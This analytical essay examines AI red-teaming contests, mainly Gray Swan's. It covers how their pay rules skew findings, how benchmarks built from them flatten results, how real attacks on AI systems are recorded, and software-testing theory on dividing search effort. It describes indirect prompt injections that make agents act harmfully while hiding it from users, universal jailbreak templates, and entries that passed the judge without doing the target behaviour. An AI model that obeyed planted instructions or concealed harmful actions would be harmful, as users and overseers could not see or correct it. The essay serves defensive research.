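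The number of attempts on each model fits this explanation. According to Gray Swan (2025), entrants made 118,905 attempts on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 62 per success, but only 76,228 on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, or 15 per success. If entrants could have earned money by repeating an attack, they would have stayed with Llama. But each cell counted only once, so a good entrant ran out of Llama cells and had to move on to harder models. Pay may not be the only reason, because entrants may also have enjoyed the challenge, and the organisers hid the models' names.

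To earn money for over-refusals, each entrant had to submit examples that were meaningfully different from one another, regardless of the model or behaviour. This requirement did not apply to successful attacks.

### Five entrants at the ceiling

The top five entrants all finished with 924 successes, and speed decided their order. The sixth had 910.

In practice, 924 was almost certainly the highest achievable score, though Gray Swan doesn't state the maximum. Five people stopped at that total, which is unlikely if they could have scored more, and it equals all 44 behaviours on exactly 21 models. The full grid of 22 models has 968 cells, but two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and one that remains anonymous, joined towards the end, and some of their cells may not have counted.

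Once an entrant has filled every cell, another success adds nothing to their leaderboard standing, however serious the weakness. Incentives change much earlier, because an entrant who expects to fill every cell can improve their rank only by filling them faster. The obvious method is to take a trick that already works and try it in each remaining cell. Checking that an attack works reliably, or looking for a second cause of the same behaviour, only slows the entrant down.

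The fastest of the five won $2,000 on the overall leaderboard, and the slowest won $1,000. With all other prizes included, their winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, and the person who won the most had come fourth. Because of those other prizes, one person could earn about two and a half times as much as another for the same final coverage.

A ceiling also makes the list of findings less informative. If an entrant has filled the grid for 21 models, the list contains exactly 21 successes for every behaviour, so each category's share of the findings equals its share of the behaviours the organisers wrote. If the organisers had written twice as many behaviours about data leaks, the winners' lists would have contained twice as many data leaks. A reader would need to know how many attempts each cell took to learn which behaviours were easier to elicit.

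### Success rates by category

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the percentage of user sessions in which an attack succeeded, and separates direct attacks from indirect prompt injections.

| Type of violation | Overall rate | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 17.1% | 29.8% | 7.8% |
| Prohibited actions | 15.9% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
| Prohibited content | 8.9% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
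| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | none reported | 7.0% |
| Whole contest | 12.7% | 27.1% | 5.7% |

Among direct attacks, those using conflicting objectives, which try to make an agent put a harmful goal ahead of its instructions, had the second-highest success rate of the four categories. The category's overall success rate was the lowest, but it has no figure for indirect attacks, which succeeded far more often than direct ones in the other three categories.

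The order of the other categories also depends on how entrants divided their time. Confidentiality breaches rank above prohibited actions, at 17.1% to 15.9%. If half the sessions in each category had involved indirect attacks, prohibited actions would have ranked higher, at 20.5% to 18.8%, with the same models. A pay rule that moved entrants towards indirect attacks could therefore reverse the ranking.

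The pay rule doesn't obviously explain why indirect attacks worked so much better, since a success by either route filled one cell. But the organisers assigned different behaviours to each route, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

Some entries counted as successes without doing what the organisers wanted. One behaviour required an agent to write at length in French, a language its instructions ruled out, but an entrant passed the automatic judge by having the agent repeat one French word that resembles an English one. Another behaviour required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but an entrant convinced it that the vials were ten times as strong, which made the price seem fair. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives these examples from a partial check and doesn't estimate how common such cases were. They are consistent with a rule that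 gave full credit for anything the judge accepted, and the speed tie-break would have made such shortcuts more attractive.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

Gray Swan's next large contest, with results published in March 2026, covered only indirect prompt injection. An attack had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action. A language model then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and every score had to pass a threshold of 7.

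This requirement set a minimum quality for successful attacks, and it lowered the success rates against some models more than others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second check. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% did. The final success rates were 8.5% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude, a 17-fold difference. Based on those figures, Gemini took the harmful action about eight times as often as Claude.

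The contest drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. It had 41 scenarios, but the success rates leave out four that the organisers used in a pilot.

| Setting | Scenarios, including pilot | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using tools such as email or shopping | 18 | 4.82% |
| Agents operating a computer screen | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding agents | 15 | 2.51% |

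The order varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on computer use than on tool use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts. The low rate for coding may also be due more to the test than to coding agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* suggests that the coding scenarios, which the organisers built from real coding sessions, more closely resembled the models' safety training.

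An attempt here means one chat with a model. In the later contest, the success rate was 3.2% of all chats, but 12.8% of the 67,634 chats for which participants requested a verdict. The earlier contest's rate was 3.5% per chat. Comparing its other figure, 12.7%, with the later contest's 3.2% could wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as safe. Even the per-chat comparison is rough because the models, tasks and standard of success had all changed.

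The paper presents its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not as real-world attack frequencies. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers would usually have to guess. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off extra safety filters. But real attackers may be able to make several attempts that build on one another, which the contest didn't allow.

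In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, a US government centre that helped with the analysis, values such contests for revealing what dedicated adversaries can find. Knowing that an attack is possible helps a defender, but it doesn't show how many people are trying it.

It's also unclear what the participants were paid to do. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) and the paper both put the prize pool at $40,000, but neither explains how Gray Swan divided it. The paper mentions a scoring structure that two government institutes advised on. Without the payment rules, nobody can tell whether pay contributed to the differences between settings. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity, so their preferences could matter as much as the prizes.

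Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign of the diminishing returns that the effort model assumes. Without diminishing returns, a searcher on flat pay would spend every hour on the easiest category. Counting each cell only once prevents this, even when a second success in the same cell would be easy.

But the steady rate was for successful attacks, many of which repeated what others had already done. The number of cells is finite, so new coverage had to slow eventually.

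### Newer contests

Gray Swan has kept the complete-set prize in its weekly *Proving Ground* contest, which rewards entrants who succeed on all four of the week's behaviours and those who are first to do so on a given model. A set of four is easier to finish than a wave of 11, so more people have a realistic chance of being rewarded for breadth.

The security company CrowdStrike used a very different rule for a contest in August and September 2026. According to its *Agents of Chaos* (2026), players manipulated AI agents to get through a fictional story in three acts, and only the top scorer in each act won money. The prizes were $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000. The score depended partly on how efficiently players used their techniques. Finding a second way past a puzzle gained a player nothing, and extra exploration could lower the score. Such a contest would produce a poor inventory of weaknesses,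 although CrowdStrike presents the game mainly as training for defenders.

### When one template fills many cells

A list of successful attacks can cover many harms and still exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Both large Gray Swan contests produced several universal attacks, the kind of template that OpenAI's biology bounties reward.

In the 2025 contest, one attack template produced violations in 58%, 50% and 45% of the behaviours tested on three Google models, and in 33% on each of two others. If the test covered all 44 behaviours, an entrant using that template could have produced violations in about 96 of the 220 combinations of model and behaviour. Their list would have seemed to show failures of confidentiality, content rules and control over actions, even though every violation came from the same template.

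The indirect injection contest had a similar case, a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation. It worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and nine of the 13 models. All 63 attacks in this group came from one participant.

To find such groups, the researchers compared the attacks' meanings numerically, much as the novelty experiments did with replies, and linked those that were nearly identical. This similarity doesn't prove that the attacks share a cause, and nobody has shown that a single repair would stop them all. If one would, the 63 attacks would count as one finding under Bugcrowd's rule of one reward per repair, while a contest that pays per cell would still count each cell they fill.

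That doesn't mean most findings were copies of each other. The researchers found only five groups of similar attacks that spanned at least three scenarios. These groups contained 117 attacks, while the benchmark built from the contest has 2,679. However, their search would have missed attacks that used the same idea in different words. In a separate analysis, the most successful strategies mostly differed between settings, and only one ranked in the top three in more than one setting. Searching several settings therefore revealed something that a specialist in one of them would have missed.

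Covering many models can be as repetitive as covering many behaviours. When the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attack that beat the strongest model was therefore likely to beat others too, but a rule that counts cells gives it the same credit as an attack that beat the weakest.

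### How benchmarks flatten the findings again

Both contests led to benchmarks, fixed collections of attacks that developers can use to test new models. Including every successful attack would have filled these collections mostly with attacks on the weakest models and the easiest behaviours, so the researchers limited how many they took from each combination of model and behaviour. This limit applied to all entrants' attacks together, whereas the contest's counting rule applied to each entrant separately.

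The 2025 benchmark included at most five attacks for each combination of behaviour and model. With 44 behaviours and 22 models, a full set would have had 4,840 attacks. The benchmark has 4,700, so almost every combination reached the limit. Contest entrants had succeeded about three times as often against Llama 3.3 70B as against the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but each model could contribute at most 220 attacks to the benchmark. Similarly, a behaviour that thousands of attempts had elicited makes up about as much of the benchmark as one that entrants rarely elicited.

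The 2026 benchmark allowed up to nine attacks per combination, but many combinations had fewer and some had none, so the limit only partly flattened the differences between models. Based on the published rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro had roughly 28 times as many successful attacks against it as Claude Opus 4.5. In the benchmark, the figures are 344 and 44, or about eight to one.

Limits like these make sense for testing because they stop one popular trick from dominating the score and make a developer deal with behaviours that few entrants tried. But the benchmark's mix of categories then depends largely on how many behaviours the organisers wrote for each. Unless the categories are reweighted, it would be a mistake to treat that mix as a forecast of real attacks or an average score as an estimate of harm.

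The limits also obscure part of the pay rule's effect. If a contest had paid for every repeat and entrants had sent in 10,000 successes for one behaviour, the benchmark would have kept only a few per model. But it can't include attacks that nobody found. In the main waves of the indirect injection contest, participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on only 13 of 37 behaviours. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of about 320 per behaviour, but spread them unevenly. The benchmark has no attacks that beat Opus in the contest on the other 24 behaviours, so readers can't tell from it which of those Opus resisted and which hardly anyone tried.

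## What is known about how often each weakness is attacked

To judge whether a contest led entrants to look for the wrong weaknesses, an organiser has to compare its results with what attackers do. Decent records of attacks exist for ordinary software. Companies publish plenty about attacks on AI systems, but little that could be used to estimate how often each weakness is attacked.

### How many software flaws attackers use

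Software vulnerabilities are easier to count because a shared register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists public ones. About 6% of published vulnerabilities have ever shown signs of exploitation, according to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*. The security company VulnCheck found that under 1% were exploited in 2025, as reported by the trade news site CIO Dive. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figure for the first half of 2026 as 1.4%.

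The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Cyentia counts exploitation in any year. Garrity divides the 495 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in those six months by the number published in the same period (which works out at about 35,000). Many of the 495 were published earlier, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new vulnerability.

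Garrity's ratio can also fall when attackers exploit more vulnerabilities. Newly exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% from the previous six months, but published ones rose 45%, which lowered the ratio by about a quarter. Anything that leads searchers to publish more flaws, including a generous bounty, also lowers the ratio.

This makes one of Garrity's comparisons hard to interpret. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, which he treats as close to the normal rate of 1.4%. But only the 1.3% is a share of one group of vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of the half-year's new vulnerabilities, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. That is a fairer benchmark, though still a rough one because some of the AI-assisted finds had been public for longer.

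### The catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue started in November 2021 with 311 entries, according to UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency team. CISA adds a vulnerability after confirming that attackers are exploiting it, and US federal civilian agencies must then fix it, as ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds 8 New Vulnerabilities to KEV After Evidence of Active Exploitation* (2026) explains.

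CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). CISA added 245 that year, including 24 that ransomware groups had used. By 10 May 2026 the total was 1,590, according to the dashboard *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

A vulnerability's absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence that attackers ignore it. VulnCheck puts real, vulnerable machines online as decoys and records who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on its decoys, and only 12 of those 61 were in the catalogue. Other lists vary widely in length. GCVE, a European vulnerability database, shows 1,307 entries from the Shadowserver Foundation, which also runs decoys, and 2,803 from a service named Previdian.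 Its list from the EU's cybersecurity agency had 32.

The choice of list affects how quickly exploitation appears to follow disclosure, as well as the total. Microsoft (2026), summarising its annual *Digital Defense Report*, counts more than 110 additions to CISA's catalogue between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. On VulnCheck's longer list, the median gap between publication and evidence of exploitation was 80 days.

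Attackers also exploit old vulnerabilities. The security company Cyble found that CISA added 60 to 70 vulnerabilities from earlier years to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in both 2023 and 2024, and more in 2025. Cyentia reports that 38% of current exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities published over ten years ago. A bounty program would normally reject a report of one of these as a duplicate, so pay rules for new findings can do little about them, and the remedy is to install existing patches.

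These lists do give some idea of which kinds of weakness attackers prefer. According to the news aggregator daily.dev's summary of an analysis by Cyble, the most common kind in CISA's 2025 additions was operating system command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run commands of their choice. A third of the vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites.

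That third depends on who was looking for exploitation. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that catalogue flaws in plugins for the WordPress content management system, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 vulnerabilities, compared with only 19 for CISA. If all 90 were in content management systems and nobody else would have noticed them, the share would have been under a fifth without the two companies.

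### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. The scores change daily. *CVE Intelligence* (2026), a data page, lists the scores' inputs as threat intelligence, details from the CVE register and patterns of past exploitation. Only about 3% of published vulnerabilities ever score above 0.5.

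Cyentia found that, with the system's third version, acting on every vulnerability that scores at least 0.1 catches 80 of every 100 that attackers go on to exploit, along with 80 that they don't.

An organiser could use these scores to set pay for software findings, but EPSS is trained on recorded exploitation, so it will tend to underrate any kind of attack that sensors miss. It also predicts whether a vulnerability will be exploited, not how much. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities reach more than 10% of organisations, so two vulnerabilities with the same score can affect very different numbers of people.

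Most weaknesses found in AI contests can't have an Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score. EPSS covers only entries in the CVE register, and a prompt that bypasses a model's rules doesn't normally get a CVE entry.

### Attacks on AI systems

The companies' threat reports cover both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI as a tool. Only the first kind bears directly on what a red-teaming contest should look for.

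A Microsoft report covering July 2025 to June 2026 comes closest to breaking down attacks by type. Malicious links made up 52% of the attack activity on AI workloads in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, jailbreaks 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These are shares of the attacks Microsoft detected on its own customers. They don't show how many attacks there were per conversation or per customer, or how many worked.

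Links may rank first partly because they are easy to detect. Security software can check a link against a list of known malicious addresses, while a jailbreak may use new wording. Microsoft's list of security alerts for AI workloads includes one for phishing links sent to an AI application, perhaps to corrupt the data it uses or to reach employees through it.

Some attacks on AI systems don't involve the model's behaviour, so an entrant who only wrote prompts would not find the flaws they exploit. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attackers who exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to language models, then stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Garrity found that 28 of the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities were in AI products. On decoys running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, attackers also installed mining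 software and collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

### Attacks that use AI

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic, is the largest count of how attackers use a model. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts 13,873 instances of attack techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of what attackers do. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, 65% to disguise files or information, and 56% to collect data from compromised computers.

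The percentages are out of 832 accounts, which Guru and colleagues chose because there was enough detail to classify what the users did. The accounts are therefore not a random sample, even of those Anthropic banned. The percentages also describe what attackers wanted from the model, not how they got it. For example, someone who breaks a malware project into innocent-looking coding questions may never need a jailbreak.

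The other reports are collections of cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies: four on covert influence operations, three on scams, and one on the targeting of individuals. These counts can't be used to estimate what share of all ChatGPT misuse is political. OpenAI warns, on its page introducing the report, that attackers rarely keep to one platform and may use several AI models, so even a complete record from one company would miss part of an operation.

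Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from incident response work, activity on Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. The February 2026 edition describes attackers using AI to get more done in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. This evidence helps show what attackers are trying, but incident response covers only victims who called for help, and Gemini's records cover only people who chose Gemini.

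Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so the report favours unusual cases, as a contest with a novelty prize does.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects harms and near-harms from AI, mostly from news stories that people submit. Its count rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to the annual AI Index report, as cited by the consultancy RockCyber. These counts can't be converted into a rate because they come without a denominator, such as the number of people using AI or the number of conversations they had.

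The incident count can change because of how editors collect reports. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, some recent and others from a search through older reporting. He warns that this process produces clusters, such as a group of stories from Kosovo. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the figures for past years also change as people add old incidents.

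The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify AI incidents. The model labels only about half as intentional, so much of the database concerns accidents rather than attacks. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. In an older version of the data, the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious-use incidents.

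Deepfakes and scams may be reported more often than data leaks by AI agents, because their victims complain and journalists write about them, whereas a company that discovers an agent has leaked its customer list may prefer to keep quiet.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Indirect prompt injections on public websites are unusual because outsiders can look for them without a company's help. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

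Most of what Google found was harmless or crude. A summary on daily.dev lists pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to influence search results, traps to keep AI systems away, and some attempts to steal data or destroy files. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many more pages that was. The search left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

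*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed about 15,000 injections, of which only 236 were plainly visible to a human reader. That is roughly 13 injections per million addresses, but the rate is hard to use. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that the study combined a general crawl with pages already filtered for signs of injection, without publishing separate results. The filtered pages would push the rate up, but Khodayari and colleagues call their measurement a lower bound.

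About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. An AI agent that reads only the text of the page would never receive them. Both studies count traps that people have set, so they don't show how many agents read the traps or obeyed them.

### Matching attacks to contest categories

The table compares these records with the categories in Gray Swan's 2025 contest and the DEF CON contest of 2023.

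| Recorded activity | Closest contest category | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and agent abuse (Microsoft, 12%) | Prohibited actions | Fair, but it doesn't separate direct from indirect attacks |
| Jailbreaks (Microsoft, 16%) | Prohibited content | Partial, since a jailbreak can also cause a leak or an action |
| Malicious links (Microsoft, 52%) | None | The label describes what the attacker sends, and contests classify what the model does |
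| Identity and credential abuse (Microsoft, 10%) | None | The attacker can log in without tricking the model |
| Web instructions to steal data (Google, no share) | Confidentiality breaches by indirect attack | Good, but with no frequency |
| Malware development (Guru and colleagues, 67% of accounts) | Prohibited content | Weak, since the attacker may not have needed to bypass anything |
| Scams and influence operations (OpenAI, case studies) | Political misinformation | Weak, since the text may be harmless without the deception around it |
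| Deepfake videos (incident databases) | None | The contests tested language models and agents |
| No clear record | Conflicting objectives | None of the sources has a comparable category |
| No attacker needed | Bad maths | The model can make the mistake without anyone attacking it |

Only 28% of the activity that Microsoft detected fits a contest category even loosely, and 62% has no counterpart. The matching activity alone can't show the overall distribution of threats because it leaves out most of the attacks. Rescaled to 100%, it would be 57% jailbreaks and 43% tool abuse.

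### Why the records mislead

A record of attacks depends on how hard people look, just as a list of findings does. Write $a_c$ for the number of attacks on category $c$ and $d_c$ for the fraction that someone detects and records. The number on record is

$$r_c = a_c \times d_c$$

If Microsoft detected 80% of malicious links but only 20% of jailbreaks, its shares of 52% and 16% would correspond to 65 actual links and 80 actual jailbreaks for every 100 attacks it detected, so jailbreaks would be more common. The order reverses whenever Microsoft is more than 3.25 times as likely to detect a link as a jailbreak. The shares for jailbreaks and tool abuse are closer, so a detection ratio above 1.33 would reverse their order.

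Quiet attacks, such as injections that the user never notices, are the least likely to be detected. Companies also choose which attacks to describe publicly, and may leave out those that would embarrass a customer or reveal how their detection works.

Records also mix attempts with successes. If attackers try one trick 1,000 times with a 1% success rate and another 50 times with a 60% success rate, the first succeeds 10 times and the second 30. The first trick is 20 times as common but produces a third as many successes. Attempts still matter because a defence that stops 99% of them today may stop fewer next year.

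Successful repairs distort the record in the other direction. Suppose attackers use a trick 10,000 times a month until the developer blocks it, then mostly give up, and the count falls to 500. The trick will look minor in the next annual report. If an organiser then stopped paying people to find variants of it, that would weaken the defence that produced the low number.

Attackers can also learn from people paid to find weaknesses. Anthropic describes a data thief, apparently linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who seemed to be collecting bug bounty submissions to research targets. The thief claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Attackers may also move to weaknesses searchers have left alone, so even perfect records of past attacks would be an uncertain guide to future ones.

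### Common attacks and harmful ones

Pranks on web pages are common and mostly do little damage. Lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network, is rare in Anthropic's data. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for it, and it made up 0.7% of recorded activity. Yet these accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker. The scores are Anthropic's own and include the potential impact of what an attacker did, so part of this link may come from how the scores are calculated.

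Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used stolen credentials to take over the central account server of a North African government agency, then copied more than 300,000 national identity records. A category that makes up 1% of attacks does more total harm than one that makes up 50% if each attack does over 50 times as much damage, and this theft surely did far more than 50 times the damage of a prank.

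Severe cases may also involve no weakness in the model. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate campaign, also built around a supposed expert body, that apparently reached only small audiences. A count would record each as one influence operation, regardless of severity.

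### Which complaints the data can support

Software records are good enough to show large mismatches between how often a weakness is reported and how often it is known to be attacked, as with cross-site scripting. For AI systems, the best available figures come from one company and show how the attacks it detected divide among categories. Modest differences in how well it detects each category could change their ranking. None of the sources gives the number of attacks per conversation or per deployed agent for the categories that contests use.

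This is too imprecise to support many complaints about misallocated effort. Suppose a contest's entrants spend 30% of their hours on tool abuse, while Microsoft's figure for its share of attacks is 12%. The contest seems to spend two and a half times too much effort on it. But if Microsoft is only a third as likely to detect tool abuse as other attacks, the true share is about 29%, and the excess disappears. In the earlier effort model, the choice between flat and breadth pay also depended on a factor of about 2.5 in harm weight. Estimating harm weight also requires damage figures, which are even scarcer.

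The data can support a complaint that a programme ignores a whole route of attack. Microsoft's telemetry, VulnCheck's decoys and Anthropic's case studies all include attackers who steal or abuse credentials. Because these sources are so different, one company's detection methods are less likely to explain the agreement. A contest that pays only for misbehaving models gives entrants no reason to look for weaknesses in how credentials are protected. That may not be a fault if the company pays for reports about servers and passwords elsewhere, such as through its ordinary bug bounty.

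## When even coverage is better than matching past attacks

Dividing search hours in proportion to past attacks, so that a category with 30% of attacks gets 30% of the hours, can do worse than dividing them evenly. This can happen even when the record of past attacks is perfect and attackers haven't yet reacted. Software testers have long argued about a similar rule, and the evidence comes from their results.

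### Testing by category and testing by use

Testers can't try every input to a program, so they choose a sample. In random testing, they draw inputs by chance, often in proportion to how often real users supply them. In category testing, called partition testing in the literature, they sort inputs into categories, such as the program's features, and try at least one from each. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute over the value of random testing to two textbooks from the late 1970s. One called it probably the poorest testing method, and the other recommended it for a program's final test.

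*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) simulated random and partition testing and found that random testing may often be more cost-effective. This surprised many testers, since random testing makes almost no use of what they know about the program. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) repeated the simulations under many more conditions. In Duran and Ntafos's set-up, each of 25 categories had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of inputs. One test per category found at least one failure 75% of the time, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. A tester could close that gap by running 32 random tests.

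The gap was wider when Hamlet and Taylor made random tests less likely to land in the categories with high failure rates. In one such run, category testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. They concluded that category testing is better only because it puts more tests where failures are likely.

A small example shows how much depends on where the fault is. A program has two categories of input, one with 90% of use and the other with 10%, and the tester can afford 50 tests. If a fraction $\theta$ of the inputs fail, then $n$ random tests find at least one failure with probability

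$$1-(1-\theta)^n$$

Suppose 2% of inputs in the large category fail and none in the small category do. Random tests drawn in proportion to use then fail 1.8% of the time. If instead 20% of inputs in the small category fail and none in the large one do, the tests fail 2% of the time.

| Location of the fault | 50 tests in proportion to use | 25 tests in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Large category, 2% of inputs fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
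| Small category, 20% of inputs fail | 0.64 | 0.996 |

The two faults are about equally bad for users, but an even split is much worse at finding one of them and almost certain to find the other.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed mathematically that category testing never does worse than random testing if all categories are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and colleagues describe a later extension to categories of different sizes. If each category gets tests in proportion to its size, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as with random testing, wherever the faults are. No other division of the tests guarantees this for every program. Size here means the number of possible inputs, but the same mathematics works for shares of use. In the example, exactly 45 tests in the large category and 5 in the small one would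 find the fault with probability 0.60 or 0.67. A tester who chooses the even split gives up that guarantee for a much better chance of finding a fault in the small category.

### Finding a fault and improving reliability

The table gives the chance that the tester finds anything, but users care about how often the program still fails after the tester repairs what turned up. In the example, testing in proportion to use leaves an average failure rate of about 0.73% whether the fault is in the large category or the small one. The even split leaves 1.09% if the fault is in the large category and less than 0.01% if it is in the small one. If the two cases are equally likely, the even split averages 0.55%. It does worse than proportional testing once the chance that the fault is in the large category exceeds about two-thirds.

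In that example, each program has only one fault. When a program has several, a method can be very good at finding faults but poor at finding the ones that matter. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) describes a program with six faults. One makes 1% of ordinary uses fail, and the other five each make 0.1% fail. The tester runs one test in each of six categories, and each category contains one fault. Each small fault has a 50% chance of showing up in its test, and the large one has a 1% chance.

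This tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time, whereas six tests drawn from ordinary use do so only 9% of the time. But the chance of reducing the overall failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less is 4.1% with category testing and 5.8% with testing by use. The average failure rate is slightly lower after category testing (1.24% compared with 1.44%), so category testing does help, but far less than you would expect from the number of faults found. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version of this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing faults while the program hardly improves. A bounty that pays for breadth without a quality floor could have the same result.

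Frankl and colleagues also work out how the best division of effort changes with the number of tests. Let $q_i$ be the share of uses that fault $i$ makes fail, $d_i$ the chance that one test finds it, and $T$ the number of tests. Suppose the tester can raise one fault's $d$ only by lowering another's by the same amount. At the best division, any two faults that both get some attention satisfy

$$q_i(1-d_i)^{T-1} = q_j(1-d_j)^{T-1}$$

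Each side is proportional to the benefit of giving that fault slightly more attention. Suppose one fault causes four times as many failures as another, and the tester has 20 percentage points of detection chance to divide between them. With a single test, all 20 points should go to the larger fault. With 11 tests, the best division is about 16 and 4, and with 101 tests it is 10.6 and 9.4. After 101 tests, the tester has almost certainly found the larger fault, so extra attention to it adds very little.

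Li and Malaiya (1994), in *On input profile selection for software testing*, similarly recommend testing only the heavily used areas when money or time is short, and testing all areas evenly when the software must be extremely reliable. By this reasoning, a small company's first bounty should concentrate on common attacks, while a large programme that has run for years should cover all kinds of attack evenly.

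### When attackers change targets

Ordinary users don't change how they use a program because a tester has repaired part of it, but attackers may. Suppose a system has two weaknesses that offer attackers gains of 8 and 2. In the past, 90% of attacks have used the more valuable one. Every 10 hours of search and repair halves what a weakness still offers, so after $e_i$ hours a weakness that began at $v_i$ offers

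$$v_i \times 2^{-e_i/10}$$

Attackers see what is left and choose the better option. The table shows what they get.

| Total hours | Even split | 90 to 10 split, following past attacks | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 (20 and 0 hours) |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 (30 and 10 hours) |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.125 (60 and 40 hours) |

A defender who has 40 hours and follows past attacks spends 36 on the first weakness and 4 on the second. The first then offers attackers about 0.7 and the second 1.5, so they switch to the second. The defender has spent several more hours on the first weakness than it needed. If six of those hours go to the second instead, each weakness offers 1. Moving another hour in either direction would make one weakness more attractive and give attackers more.

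The best defence therefore leaves the attacker the same amount to gain from either weakness. The first weakness starts out offering four times as much as the second, so it needs two more halvings, or 20 more hours, whatever the budget. An even split never makes up this difference, and with a budget of 20 hours or more it always leaves attackers twice as much as the best split does. Matching past attacks does better than the even split on small budgets, but it gives the second weakness only a tenth of the hours, so it falls behind as the budget grows. The two rules tie at 50 hours, and beyond that even coverage is better.

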